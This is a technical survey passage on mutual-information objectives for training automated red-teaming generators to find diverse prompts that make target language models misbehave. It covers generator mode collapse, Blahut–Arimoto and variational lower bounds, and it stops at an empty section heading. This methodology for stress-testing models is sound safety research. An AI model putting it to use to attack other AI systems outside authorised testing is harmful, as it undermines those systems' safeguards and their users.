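# Mutual-information objectives for generating diverse test inputs to language models

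## Test inputs, model responses and mutual information

Automated red teaming uses one language model to search for inputs that make another misbehave. Developers do this before releasing a model because hand-written tests are expensive and always too few. A mutual-information objective is one way to guide the search. It rewards a set of test prompts when the responses differ from prompt to prompt, so that someone who saw only a response could make a good guess at the prompt.

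*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a setup that later work still uses. A generator writes a prompt $x$. The target model, the model under test, samples a response $y$ from its distribution $p(y \mid x)$, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A classifier then scores the response, for instance as offensive or not. The generator can be a trained model or any other procedure that samples prompts. It usually works within some context $C$, such as a topic, a task or a user query, that stays fixed while the prompts vary.

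Queries take time and money, so in *DiveR-CT* (2024), a paper on training generators for variety, the tester can query the target a fixed number of times and wants the resulting set of successful prompts to be as diverse as possible. If the tester can make a thousand queries and uses nine hundred on rewordings of one question, they measure a single weakness very precisely but learn little about the rest of the model.

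### Why generators repeat themselves

The obvious way to train a generator is to reward it whenever a test succeeds. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective in roughly this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator and $R(y)$ scores how bad the target's response is. The second term is a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, normally the pretrained model from which training started. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

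Perez and colleagues included a penalty of this kind to stop the generator from converging on a single high-scoring prompt, but it only partly worked. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Questions sampled from an untrained generator drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty raised that rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew offensive replies.

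The collapse can be much more severe. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-2 to write prompts that would draw false statements from GPT-3. They rewarded prompts for drawing responses that a classifier judged false, and added a diversity term that rewarded prompts for being far from the others in the same batch. When they retrained without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same garbled string of politicians' names. In a parallel experiment on toxic text, the generator trained without the term wrote little except the words "would" and "you", and none of the target's completions were toxic. A generator can therefore collapse without finding even one good attack. Casper and colleagues still saw some collapse with the diversity term. The models they used are old and small by present standards.

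Hong and colleagues explain that generators repeat prompts because nothing in the objective rewards a test for being new. A generator that has found a few effective prompts can reuse them without losing reward, and training makes those prompts more likely each time they succeed.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a statement about the dynamics of training. In an idealised model where the generator picks among outputs and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, they show that

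$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The probability multiplies the advantage, and this is the source of the trouble. Take two prompts that always succeed, one with probability 0.3 and the other with 0.1, and let everything else fail. The average reward is 0.4, so both have an advantage of 0.6, but the first gets a push of 0.18 and the second a push of 0.06. The more common prompt pulls ahead although it is no better. (The argument does need some failures in the mix. If every output earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and nothing would move.)

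A KL penalty changes the objective and therefore the endpoint. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out, the best possible generator under such a penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(\bar R(x)/\beta\big)$$

with $\bar R(x)$ the average score of the responses that $x$ draws. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If one prompt works 81% of the time and another 80%, and $\beta$ is 0.001, the optimum multiplies the first prompt's relative probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the two prompts score exactly the same, they keep whatever proportions they had in the reference model, so a rare but equally good attack stays rare.

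Under a strict pass/fail score, all successes tie, so the ideal distribution keeps their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network generally cannot represent that distribution. When $\beta$ is small, training then favours whichever reachable distribution succeeds slightly more often, however narrow it is. This prediction is qualitative, but it fits what experimenters see.

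Newer generators also lose diversity. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter generator with a success-only reward while training the target to resist. After 24 updates, the spread of prompts written for the same harmful goal, measured by distances between sentence embeddings, had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value in all three runs, while attacks succeeded increasingly often. In two of the runs, the spread first rose well above its starting value.

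*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether attacks become less diverse because the target learns to refuse old ones, leaving fewer that work. The attacks narrowed sooner when the target was frozen, with the generator keeping 50% of its original spread after twelve updates, compared with 89% when the target was also training. Each condition was run only once, and Tava does not claim to have isolated one cause, though the records point towards the success-only reward. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes automated red teaming at scale, lists among its goals an attacker that does not collapse to a single style.

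The most direct way to make prompts more diverse is to give the generator an extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones, usually judged by wording or sentence embeddings. But testers want to vary the target model's behaviour, and a generator can keep changing its wording without changing how the target responds. Mutual information is one way to include the target's responses in the measure of diversity.

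### Entropy and mutual information

Start with uncertainty about the response alone. The entropy of $Y$ is the average surprise at learning its value, where an outcome is more surprising the less probable it is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

Shannon (1948) noted in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that the choice of logarithm base only sets the unit. Natural logarithms give nats, and one bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss, equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

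The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the response that remains, on average, once one knows the prompt. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, the amount of information the response gives about the prompt.

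Suppose the generator writes two prompts, A and B, equally often, and $Y$ records only whether the target refuses. The target refuses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Overall, it refuses half the time, so $H(Y) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.37 nats, or a little over half a bit. Someone who sees a refusal and guesses that the prompt was A will be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess made without seeing the response.

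Now suppose A and B are paraphrases, and the target refuses both 90% of the time. Learning which one the generator sent does not change the forecast of whether the target will refuse, so the mutual information is zero, even if the two prompts share no words. Adding a hundred more paraphrases with the same refusal rate would still give zero, although a measure of textual variety would rate that set highly.

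| Refusal rate, A | Refusal rate, B | $H(Y)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ | $I(X;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the third row, the responses are as varied as they can be, but the mutual information is zero because all of the variety comes from the target's own randomness and none from the choice of prompt. The last row shows the maximum for two equally frequent prompts. With $n$ equally frequent prompts, the maximum is $\ln n$, provided the response can take at least $n$ different values. If the response is recorded only as a refusal or not, the mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 2$, however many prompts there are.

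The choice of $Y$ can also raise the mutual information. Suppose the tester records the full text of the response instead of whether the target refused. If A is in English, B is the same request in French, and the target replies in the language of the request, then the text identifies the prompt and the mutual information rises to $\ln 2$, even if the refusal rates are identical. Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and mutual information likewise reflects differences between responses whether or not a tester cares about them.

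Conditional mutual information does the same calculation within each context and then averages over contexts:

$$I(X;Y \mid C) = \sum_c p(c)\, I(X;Y \mid C=c) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

Suppose two topics come up equally often, and the target refuses 90% of requests on the first and 10% on the second, whatever the wording. Each prompt reveals its topic, so the ordinary mutual information between prompts and refusals is again 0.37 nats. Within each topic it is zero, so the conditional mutual information is also zero. If the tester assigns the topics, the generator should not be rewarded for the difference between them, and only the conditional version leaves that difference out. To score well on it, the generator has to find prompts within a single topic that the target responds to differently.

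### Response log-likelihoods

With two prompts and two outcomes one can estimate everything by counting. With free text this is hopeless, because the target will hardly ever write the same paragraph twice. What helps is that a language model assigns a probability to any text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far, and the response log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms:

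$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Mutual information is the average, over prompts and their responses, of $\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y)$. The second term requires the probability of the same response averaged over all the prompts the generator might have sent, $p(y) = \sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y \mid x')$, so the tester needs to score responses under prompts that did not produce them. In the refusal example, a refusal after A contributes $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.59$, and computing the 0.5 requires the probability of a refusal after B as well as after A.

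The tester's access to the model determines which prompt-response pairs can be scored. With the model's weights, the tester can compute the log-likelihood of any response given any prompt in one pass, without generating anything. An interface that returns log-probabilities for the tokens it has just generated provides $\ln p(y \mid x)$ for the true pair, but not for mismatched pairs unless it also scores text that the user supplies. If an interface returns only text, the tester can't get log-likelihoods for either kind of pair. The tester can still send each prompt many times and count refusals or some other coarse outcome, but this takes many more queries.

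Much of the literature assumes the last and most limited case. Perez and colleagues deliberately required no access to the target's internals. Casper and colleagues wanted GPT-3's internal activations for a different step of their method, but could not get them through the interface and used a separate text encoder instead.

Even with access to the model's weights, the computed likelihood of a response can be inaccurate. The target model used by Perez and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens, those that together made up 80% of the probability at each step, so a likelihood computed from the unmodified model describes a somewhat different distribution from the one that produced the responses. The likelihood is even harder to compute for models that write out hidden reasoning before they reply, because the probability of the visible reply is a sum over every chain of reasoning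 that could have led to it.

Even with full access to the model, averaging over prompts is difficult because a generator can write far more prompts than anyone could score. $p(y)$ can therefore be computed exactly only for small, fixed sets of prompts, and practical methods replace the exact mutual information with a lower bound that can be computed from a sample of prompts and responses.

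## Choosing inputs so that their responses can be told apart

With the target model fixed, the generator controls only how often it writes each prompt in each context, which is the distribution $p(x \mid c)$. The objective is to choose that distribution so that prompts and responses share as much information as possible:

$$\max_{p(x \mid c)} I(X;Y \mid C) = \max_{p(x \mid c)} \big[\, H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) \,\big]$$

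To raise the first entropy, the generator has to find prompts that together produce many different responses. The second entropy is subtracted, so the generator also raises the objective by choosing prompts whose responses are predictable.

A single prompt can satisfy either term alone. Suppose the target picks uniformly when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Sending that request repeatedly gives a response entropy of $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats, but knowing the prompt removes none of the uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. Sending only a request to repeat the word "apple" leaves no uncertainty about the response but produces no variety. Requests to repeat a hundred different words, sent equally often, score the full 4.6 nats, though a tester would learn little from them.

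The practitioners who took part in *Beyond One Output* (2026) already made this distinction informally. They wanted to know how varied the outputs were for one input, and whether the differences they saw after changing a prompt were "meaningful or just noise". The second entropy measures this noise. One practitioner found single outputs so misleading that she had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

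Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, estimated both terms for language models. They put each of 500 inputs from a dataset into a template and recorded the model's probabilities for the possible answers. The entropy of the averaged probabilities gave $H(Y)$, and the average of the separate entropies gave $H(Y \mid X)$. For each dataset, they picked the template with the highest mutual information out of 20. On the largest GPT-3 model, this closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best template's, without any labelled answers. The result shows that both terms can be measured and that mutual information can track accuracy, but it is not evidence about test generation, because they kept the inputs fixed, varied the template, and trained no model.

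*A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) describes prompt engineering in general as maximising $I(X;Y)$ over the template and the mapping from raw output to answer, and calls the maximum a capacity. In information theory, capacity normally means instead the maximum over input distributions for a fixed channel, which is the problem a tester faces.

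### Channel capacity and empowerment

A communication channel is anything that turns an input into an output with known probabilities. A target model is one, with prompts going in and responses coming out. Its capacity in a given context is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve:

$$\mathcal{C} = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

If each prompt fully determines its response, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different responses across the prompts. When responses vary randomly, $e^{\mathcal{C}}$ is an effective number of distinguishable responses. The two prompts from the refusal example, refused 90% and 10% of the time, have a capacity of 0.37 nats, which corresponds to about 1.45 distinguishable responses.

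When the inputs are an agent's actions and the outputs are what it later observes, the same maximum is called empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how many options an agent has. An agent that gets the same outcome whatever it does has zero empowerment. The intuition, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, is that an agent should prefer states in which its actions have the greatest perceptible influence, even if it has no particular goal yet.

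The same mathematics applies to test generation, but testers use it differently. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the distribution that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a state, and an empowered agent then chooses its actions by some other rule. A tester samples the test prompts from that distribution.

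Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply the idea to language models acting in text games and on web pages. They measure the information between a model's actions and later states, given the current state. They compute it for the actions the model actually takes, without maximisation, and call the result effective empowerment. A high value means that the model strongly influences its surroundings, whereas in test generation the model under test is the channel, and a high value means that the prompts strongly influence the model.

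Salge and colleagues add the condition that the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ must describe what happens when someone deliberately sends $x$. A tester who sends the prompts meets this condition automatically, but someone who estimates the probabilities from chat logs might not. For example, a children's homework service would attract different questions from other services and also run with a stricter system prompt. Someone using its logs could then mistake the effects of the system prompt for effects of the questions.

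### The Blahut–Arimoto iteration

For a short list of prompts and a short list of outcomes, a standard algorithm finds the best distribution exactly. Blahut and Arimoto published it independently in 1972. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set it out for actions, and it works the same way for prompts. Fix one context, start with every prompt equally likely, and repeat three steps:

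1. Compute the pooled distribution of responses, $p(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$.
2. For each prompt, compute how far its responses stand out from the pool, $d(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$.
3. Multiply each $p(x)$ by $e^{d(x)}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

The average of $d(x)$ under the current distribution is the current mutual information.

For example, a target might refuse prompt A and its paraphrase A′ 90% of the time each, and prompt B 10% of the time. If the three prompts have equal shares, the pooled refusal rate is 63%. B differs more from the pool than A does ($d$ is 0.62 for B and 0.19 for A), so B's share grows.

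| Distribution | A | A′ | B | $I(X;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.332 |
| After one update | 28.2% | 28.2% | 43.6% | 0.363 |
| After two updates | 26.2% | 26.2% | 47.7% | 0.367 |
| Limit | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.368 |

The limit is the value for A and B alone, so the paraphrase A′ adds nothing. The algorithm still keeps A′, because any split of the first half between A and A′ gives the same mutual information, and equal starting shares stay equal. The objective stops paraphrases from taking more than their combined share, but its value does not depend on how many there are.

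If we add a prompt D that the target refuses exactly half the time, it ends up with no weight. At the limit, half the responses in the pool are also refusals, so D produces the same mix of responses as the pool and $d(D)$ is zero. Each further round then cuts D's share by about 31%. The objective favours the extremes, A and B, even though a tester might be quite interested in a request that gets through half the time.

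This has a bearing on the collapse described earlier. Under a plain success reward, a prompt that becomes more common keeps its reward and pulls further ahead. Here, a more common prompt fills the pool with its own responses, which makes them stand out less, and its $d$ falls. A generator that writes only one prompt gets exactly zero. Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, states the general limit: conditional mutual information cannot exceed the conditional entropy of either variable. In the present notation,

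$$I(X;Y \mid C) \le \min\big[H(X \mid C),\, H(Y \mid C)\big]$$

so the generator cannot score 2 nats without at least 2 nats of variety in its prompts. Variety in the prompts is necessary but, as the paraphrases show, not sufficient.

For finite lists, mutual information is a concave function of the input distribution when the channel is fixed, so any local maximum is also a global one. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) notes that a distribution the updates no longer change meets the optimality conditions. (A prompt that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the algorithm starts from equal shares.) The algorithm can also stop once it is provably within a chosen distance of the capacity, as *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) describes. The capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest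 current $d(x)$. In the example, these bounds are 0.363 and 0.455 after one update, and 0.367 and 0.398 after two.

Jung and colleagues show why the maximisation matters with a more lopsided case, in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, it ends up in the first state 99% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (more precisely, 0.056), almost the same as if the agent had no influence. The best distribution gives half the probability to the last action and splits the other half among the remaining 99, which yields $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

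Blahut–Arimoto reaches the optimum in one update. Each of the 99 actions has $d = \ln(1/0.99)$, about 0.01, and the odd action has $d = \ln 100$, about 4.6. Multiplying each weight by $e^{d}$ therefore raises the odd action's weight from 0.01 to 1 and the total weight of the others to 1.

If the actions are prompts, this example describes a tester who has 99 requests that always draw the same refusal and one that always gets an answer. Weighting them equally would make the choice of prompt appear hardly to matter. Maximizing the objective instead allocates half of all queries to the prompt that gets an answer.

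Longer inputs tend to make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues also studied a world with three states and two actions, where some sequences of actions lead into a state with no exit. From one starting state, the effective number of outcomes under a uniform choice of sequences fell from 2 to 1.14 as the sequences grew from one action to five, because most of the 32 five-action sequences ended in that state. Under the best distribution, the number stayed at 2.

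The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a complete table of $p(y \mid x)$. Building a usable table of refusal rates for a hundred prompts, each sent fifty times, would take 5,000 queries. A table of all free-text prompts is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ possible prompts even at a length of twenty tokens. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, cite the same problem with action sequences as their reason for replacing the algorithm with an approximation. *MOSAIC* (2024) runs Blahut–Arimoto on language models, but keeps the table manageable by treating the choice of which model from a set is writing as the input and the next token after a given piece of text as the output.

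There is a second way to read the iteration, and it leads to the approximations. By symmetry, the objective also equals $H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Y, C)$: the generator should write many different prompts, and someone who sees the response should be able to tell which one it was. Let $q(x \mid y)$ be the probability that such a guesser gives to prompt $x$ after seeing response $y$. As *New Algorithms for Computing Sibson Capacity and Arimoto Capacity* (2024) recounts, Arimoto and Blahut proved that

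$$I(X;Y) = \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{q(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right]$$

with the maximum at the guesser who applies Bayes' rule correctly. Each round of the algorithm works out that ideal guesser for the current prompts, then shifts probability towards the prompts it identifies most confidently. A guesser who is less than ideal gives a smaller number, so anyone who can train a reasonable guesser has a lower bound on the mutual information without needing the full table.

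### Conditioning and the chain rule

Since $I(X;Y \mid C)$ is an average over contexts, and the generator can use a different distribution in each one, its maximum is the average of the contexts' separate capacities. Some contexts may contribute nothing. Cukier, who studies the phrases before and after a fixed query, notes that the conditional mutual information is zero when the query alone determines what follows, as "Carpe" determines "Diem". Similarly, if a system prompt makes the target always give the same reply, no choice of test prompts can raise the score in that context.

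How conditioning changes the reward follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(X,C;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y \mid C)$$

The left side is the total information that the prompt and the context together give about the response. The first term on the right is the information from the context alone, and the second is what the prompt adds. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity in experimental design to split the information from an observation into information about which family of models is right and information about the parameters within that family.

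Suppose two topics have two prompts each, and all four prompts are equally frequent. On the first topic, the target refuses one prompt 100% of the time and the other 80%. On the second, it refuses one 20% of the time and the other 0%. Each prompt belongs to only one topic, so the left side equals the ordinary $I(X;Y)$, which is 0.443 nats. The topic accounts for 0.368 nats of that, and the choice of prompt within a topic accounts for the remaining 0.075.

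The average probability $p(y)$ depends on which comparison prompts go into it, and a tester who mistakenly draws them from both topics rewards the generator for all 0.443. For the prompt that the target always refuses, comparison prompts from both topics give an average refusal rate of 50%, so the refusal's reward is $\ln(1/0.5)$, or 0.69. Comparison prompts from its own topic give an average of 90% and a reward of $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11, so most of the larger reward is for being on that topic.

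If the generator chooses the topic, it can easily increase its reward by changing topic often. If the tester assigns the topic, the generator can still increase its reward by writing prompts that make the topic more obvious in the response, for instance by asking the target to restate it. Drawing the comparison prompts from the same context removes both incentives.

Conditioning on context can also raise the mutual information. Suppose each context is a yes-or-no question, the generator adds a hint that the answer is yes or that it is no, and the target always agrees with the hint. Suppose also that we record only whether the target's answer is correct. If half the questions have the answer yes, each hint produces correct answers half the time, so the unconditional mutual information is zero. For any one question, however, the hint determines whether the target is correct, and the conditional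 mutual information reaches $\ln 2$. Salge and colleagues give the corresponding result for empowerment: an agent that can tell which state it is in has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that cannot. Their result assumes the same set of actions in every state, so it does not apply to the two-topic example, where the prompts differ between topics.

### Information between which variables?

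Papers on language models apply mutual information to several pairs of variables, often under the same name. The objective here is the mutual information between the prompt and the target's response. It is easily confused with the mutual information between an instruction and the prompt the generator writes from it, and with the mutual information between responses and an unknown property of the model.

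An instruction generator may receive a latent code $Z$, a label such as a number from 1 to 10, and write a different kind of prompt for each value. The mutual information $I(Z;X \mid C)$ is high when a reader could identify the code from the prompt. *UpSkill* (2026), one of the latent-code methods covered in a later section, aims for varied responses by learning skills with mutual information. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) studies a related question, how far a user's text reveals the task they have in mind. Communication is fully revealing when the model could infer the task unambiguously from anything the user might write.

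$I(Z;X \mid C)$ does not include the target's response. Suppose the ten codes select ten languages, the generator writes the same request in each, and the target refuses all of them at the same rate. The code can be identified exactly from the prompt, so their mutual information is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. But if the tester records only refusals, the responses provide no information about the prompt. Conversely, if a generator ignores its code and picks at random among ten prompts with ten distinct responses, the mutual information is 2.3 nats between prompt and response and zero between code and prompt.

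Some methods measure the information between the code and the response instead. The code can affect the response only through the prompt, so within a context

$$I(Z;Y \mid C) \le \min\big[\,I(Z;X \mid C),\; I(X;Y \mid C)\,\big]$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Passing a message through a further step cannot add information about where it came from. A high value on the left is therefore evidence that both steps preserve information, while a high value for one step alone is little evidence about the other.

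Bayesian experimental design is a way to choose experiments whose outcomes are informative about an unknown, $\theta$. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), the expected information gain of an experiment is the mutual information between its outcome and $\theta$, given the design. For a language model, the design is the prompt, the outcome is the response, and $\theta$ might be the model's identity or its ability at some task.

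In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified which of 94 models was behind an interface by asking for one-word answers, such as the name of a bird. He chose the questions one at a time, each time adding the one that most raised the probability assigned to the true model. With two answers to each of ten questions chosen this way, he named the right model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random questions.

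"Name a bird" and "Name a dessert" were among the first ten questions in both of Parikh's selection runs, and they show how much the two quantities can differ. Bird names and desserts do not overlap, so for any single model the answer identifies the question, and a generator that alternated between the two would score the full $\ln 2$. It would score just as much if every model answered "sparrow" and "tiramisu", but Parikh would then learn nothing about which model he was talking to. Conversely, a generator that writes only one prompt always scores zero, even though a single well-chosen question can reveal a good deal about the model.

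*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) applies experimental design to a version of Battleship in which agents ask yes-or-no questions about a hidden board. The most informative question is one whose answer is about equally likely to be yes or no. This seems to conflict with the test-generation objective, which gave no weight to prompt D even though the target refused it half the time. But the uncertainty has a different source in each case. Someone who could see the Battleship board would know the true answer, while prompt D's outcome stays uncertain even for someone who knows the target's refusal rates exactly.

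Similar reasoning appears in evaluation. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the evaluator repeatedly picks the test item with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate of the model's ability. Fisher information measures how precisely the evaluator could estimate that ability from the model's answer. The most informative items change as the estimate changes.

The prompt-response objective contains no such estimate. It treats $p(y \mid x)$ as fixed, and its value does not depend on what the tester knows. A tester who had already measured the refusal rate of every prompt on a list could still find a distribution over the list with high mutual information, even though they would learn nothing about the rates by sending those prompts again.

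## Lower bounds that can be computed from samples

Even a tester with the target's weights cannot compute mutual information exactly, because $p(y)$ averages the probability of a response over every prompt the generator could write. Averaging over a random sample of prompts instead can greatly overestimate the mutual information. For example, if the generator has a million equally likely prompts and only one could plausibly have produced a given response, a thousand fresh prompts will miss that one 99.9% of the time. The sampled average is then near zero and its logarithm is a large negative number, which makes the estimate far too high. The methods below instead compute a quantity whose error has a known direction, at least on average.

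We fix one context and omit it from the notation to keep the formulas short. The conditional version averages the results over contexts, as before.

### Guessing the prompt from the response

David Barber and Felix Agakov published the simplest of these bounds in 2003. It uses the guesser $q(x \mid y)$ from the discussion of the Blahut–Arimoto iteration. For any guesser,

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(x \mid y)}{q(x \mid y)}\right]$$

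because the two logarithms add up to $\ln\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}$. The last term is the average KL divergence of the guesser from the correct answer by Bayes' rule. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Dropping it leaves the Barber–Agakov bound:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(x \mid y)\big] + H(X)$$

In the earlier example of two prompts with refusal rates of 90% and 10%, the bound depends on how confident the guesser is. The ideal guesser is 90% confident in A after a refusal and 90% confident in B otherwise, which gives the true value of 0.37 nats. A guesser that is always 70% confident gives 0.25, and one that is always 99% confident gives 0.22. At 99.9% the bound is about 0.001, even though this guesser picks the right prompt exactly as often as the ideal one, because the bound heavily penalises confident mistakes.

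For free text, the guesser can be a language model trained to predict the prompt from the response. The tester also needs $\ln p(x)$, the log-probability that the generator assigns to its own prompt. This is easy to get when the generator is a language model with accessible weights, and usually impossible when the prompts come from a human-written collection or a complicated search. Poole, Ozair and colleagues point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that even without knowing $H(X)$, one can compare how much two variables reveal about $X$, because $H(X)$ is the same for both. A tester could use this to compare two target models on the same set of prompts.

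In many applications $X$ is fixed data, so people drop $H(X)$ from the training objective as a constant. That would be a mistake when training a generator, because the generator determines $H(X)$. Without it, the generator does best by always producing the same prompt, since that prompt is perfectly predictable.

The bound's main weakness is that a good guesser may be hard to build. Poole and colleagues note that the difficulty grows when $X$ is high-dimensional and $Y$ leaves much uncertainty about it. The tester should evaluate the guesser on pairs held out from training, since a model that has memorised its training pairs would give an inflated figure.

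### Scoring pairs with a critic

A critic $f(x,y)$ only has to score how well a response fits a prompt. The scores need not be probabilities. Poole and colleagues show how to turn any critic into a guesser, by reweighting the generator's own distribution:

$$q(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{f(x,y)}}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big]$$

Putting this into the Barber–Agakov bound cancels $p(x)$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln Z(y)]$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm outside can only lower the result. This gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

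$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big]$$

The first average is over true prompt-response pairs, and the second is over prompts and responses drawn independently of each other. The bound requires no likelihoods, so a tester can use it even when the interface returns only text.

In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2018), Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues introduced MINE, which uses a neural network as the critic. Each training step draws a batch of true pairs, makes mismatched pairs by shuffling one side, evaluates the bound on the batch, and adjusts the critic to raise it. The batch gradients are biased because their formula divides by an average computed from the same small batch. Replacing that average with a running one over many batches reduces the bias. On pairs of correlated 20-dimensional Gaussians, where the true value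 has a formula, MINE was markedly more accurate than a standard nearest-neighbour estimator. However, *CCMI* (2019), a paper on estimating conditional mutual information, reports that MINE's estimates are very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate.

A more basic problem is that the inequality holds for the exact averages, but the tester has only sampled ones. The logarithm of a sampled average tends to be too low, and because the formula subtracts this logarithm, the estimate tends to be too high. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's sampled estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

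A small example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the generator has 1,000 equally likely prompts, each with its own unique response, so that the true value is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. The ideal critic has $e^{f} = p(y \mid x)/p(y)$. An independently drawn prompt and response match once in a thousand times, in which case this ratio is 1,000, and otherwise it is zero, so the exact average is 1. With 100 independent pairs, about 90% of batches contain no match, so their average is zero and the estimate is infinite (a real critic has finite scores, so it would give a very large number instead). In another 9% of batches, exactly one pair matches, so the average is 10 and the estimate is $6.9 - 2.3 = 4.6$, well below the true value.

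Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this is a general problem. Let $r$ be the ideal ratio and draw $n$ independent prompt-response pairs. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right] \ge \frac{e^{I(X;Y)} - 1}{n}$$

The proof starts from the variance of $r$ under independent draws, which is $\mathbb{E}[r^2] - 1$ because $r$ has mean 1. Weighting independent draws by $r$ gives the distribution of true pairs, so $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ equals the average of $r$ over true pairs, which is at least $e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln r]} = e^{I(X;Y)}$. With 64 samples, the variance of the average of $r$ is therefore at least about 2.3 at 5 nats and 344 at 10 nats. The variance of MINE's estimate obeys the same inequality in the limit of large $n$, so keeping that variance constant takes a number of samples that grows exponentially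 with the mutual information.

The NWJ variant, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, subtracts $\mathbb{E}[e^{f-1}]$ instead of the logarithm. For any critic, sampling gives unbiased estimates of the bound and its gradients, but the variance of the estimated bound grows just as fast. Song and Ermon clipped the ratios when averaging over independent pairs, which cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude relative to NWJ, with similar bias, on one of their benchmarks. The clipped quantity is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

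### The contrastive bound

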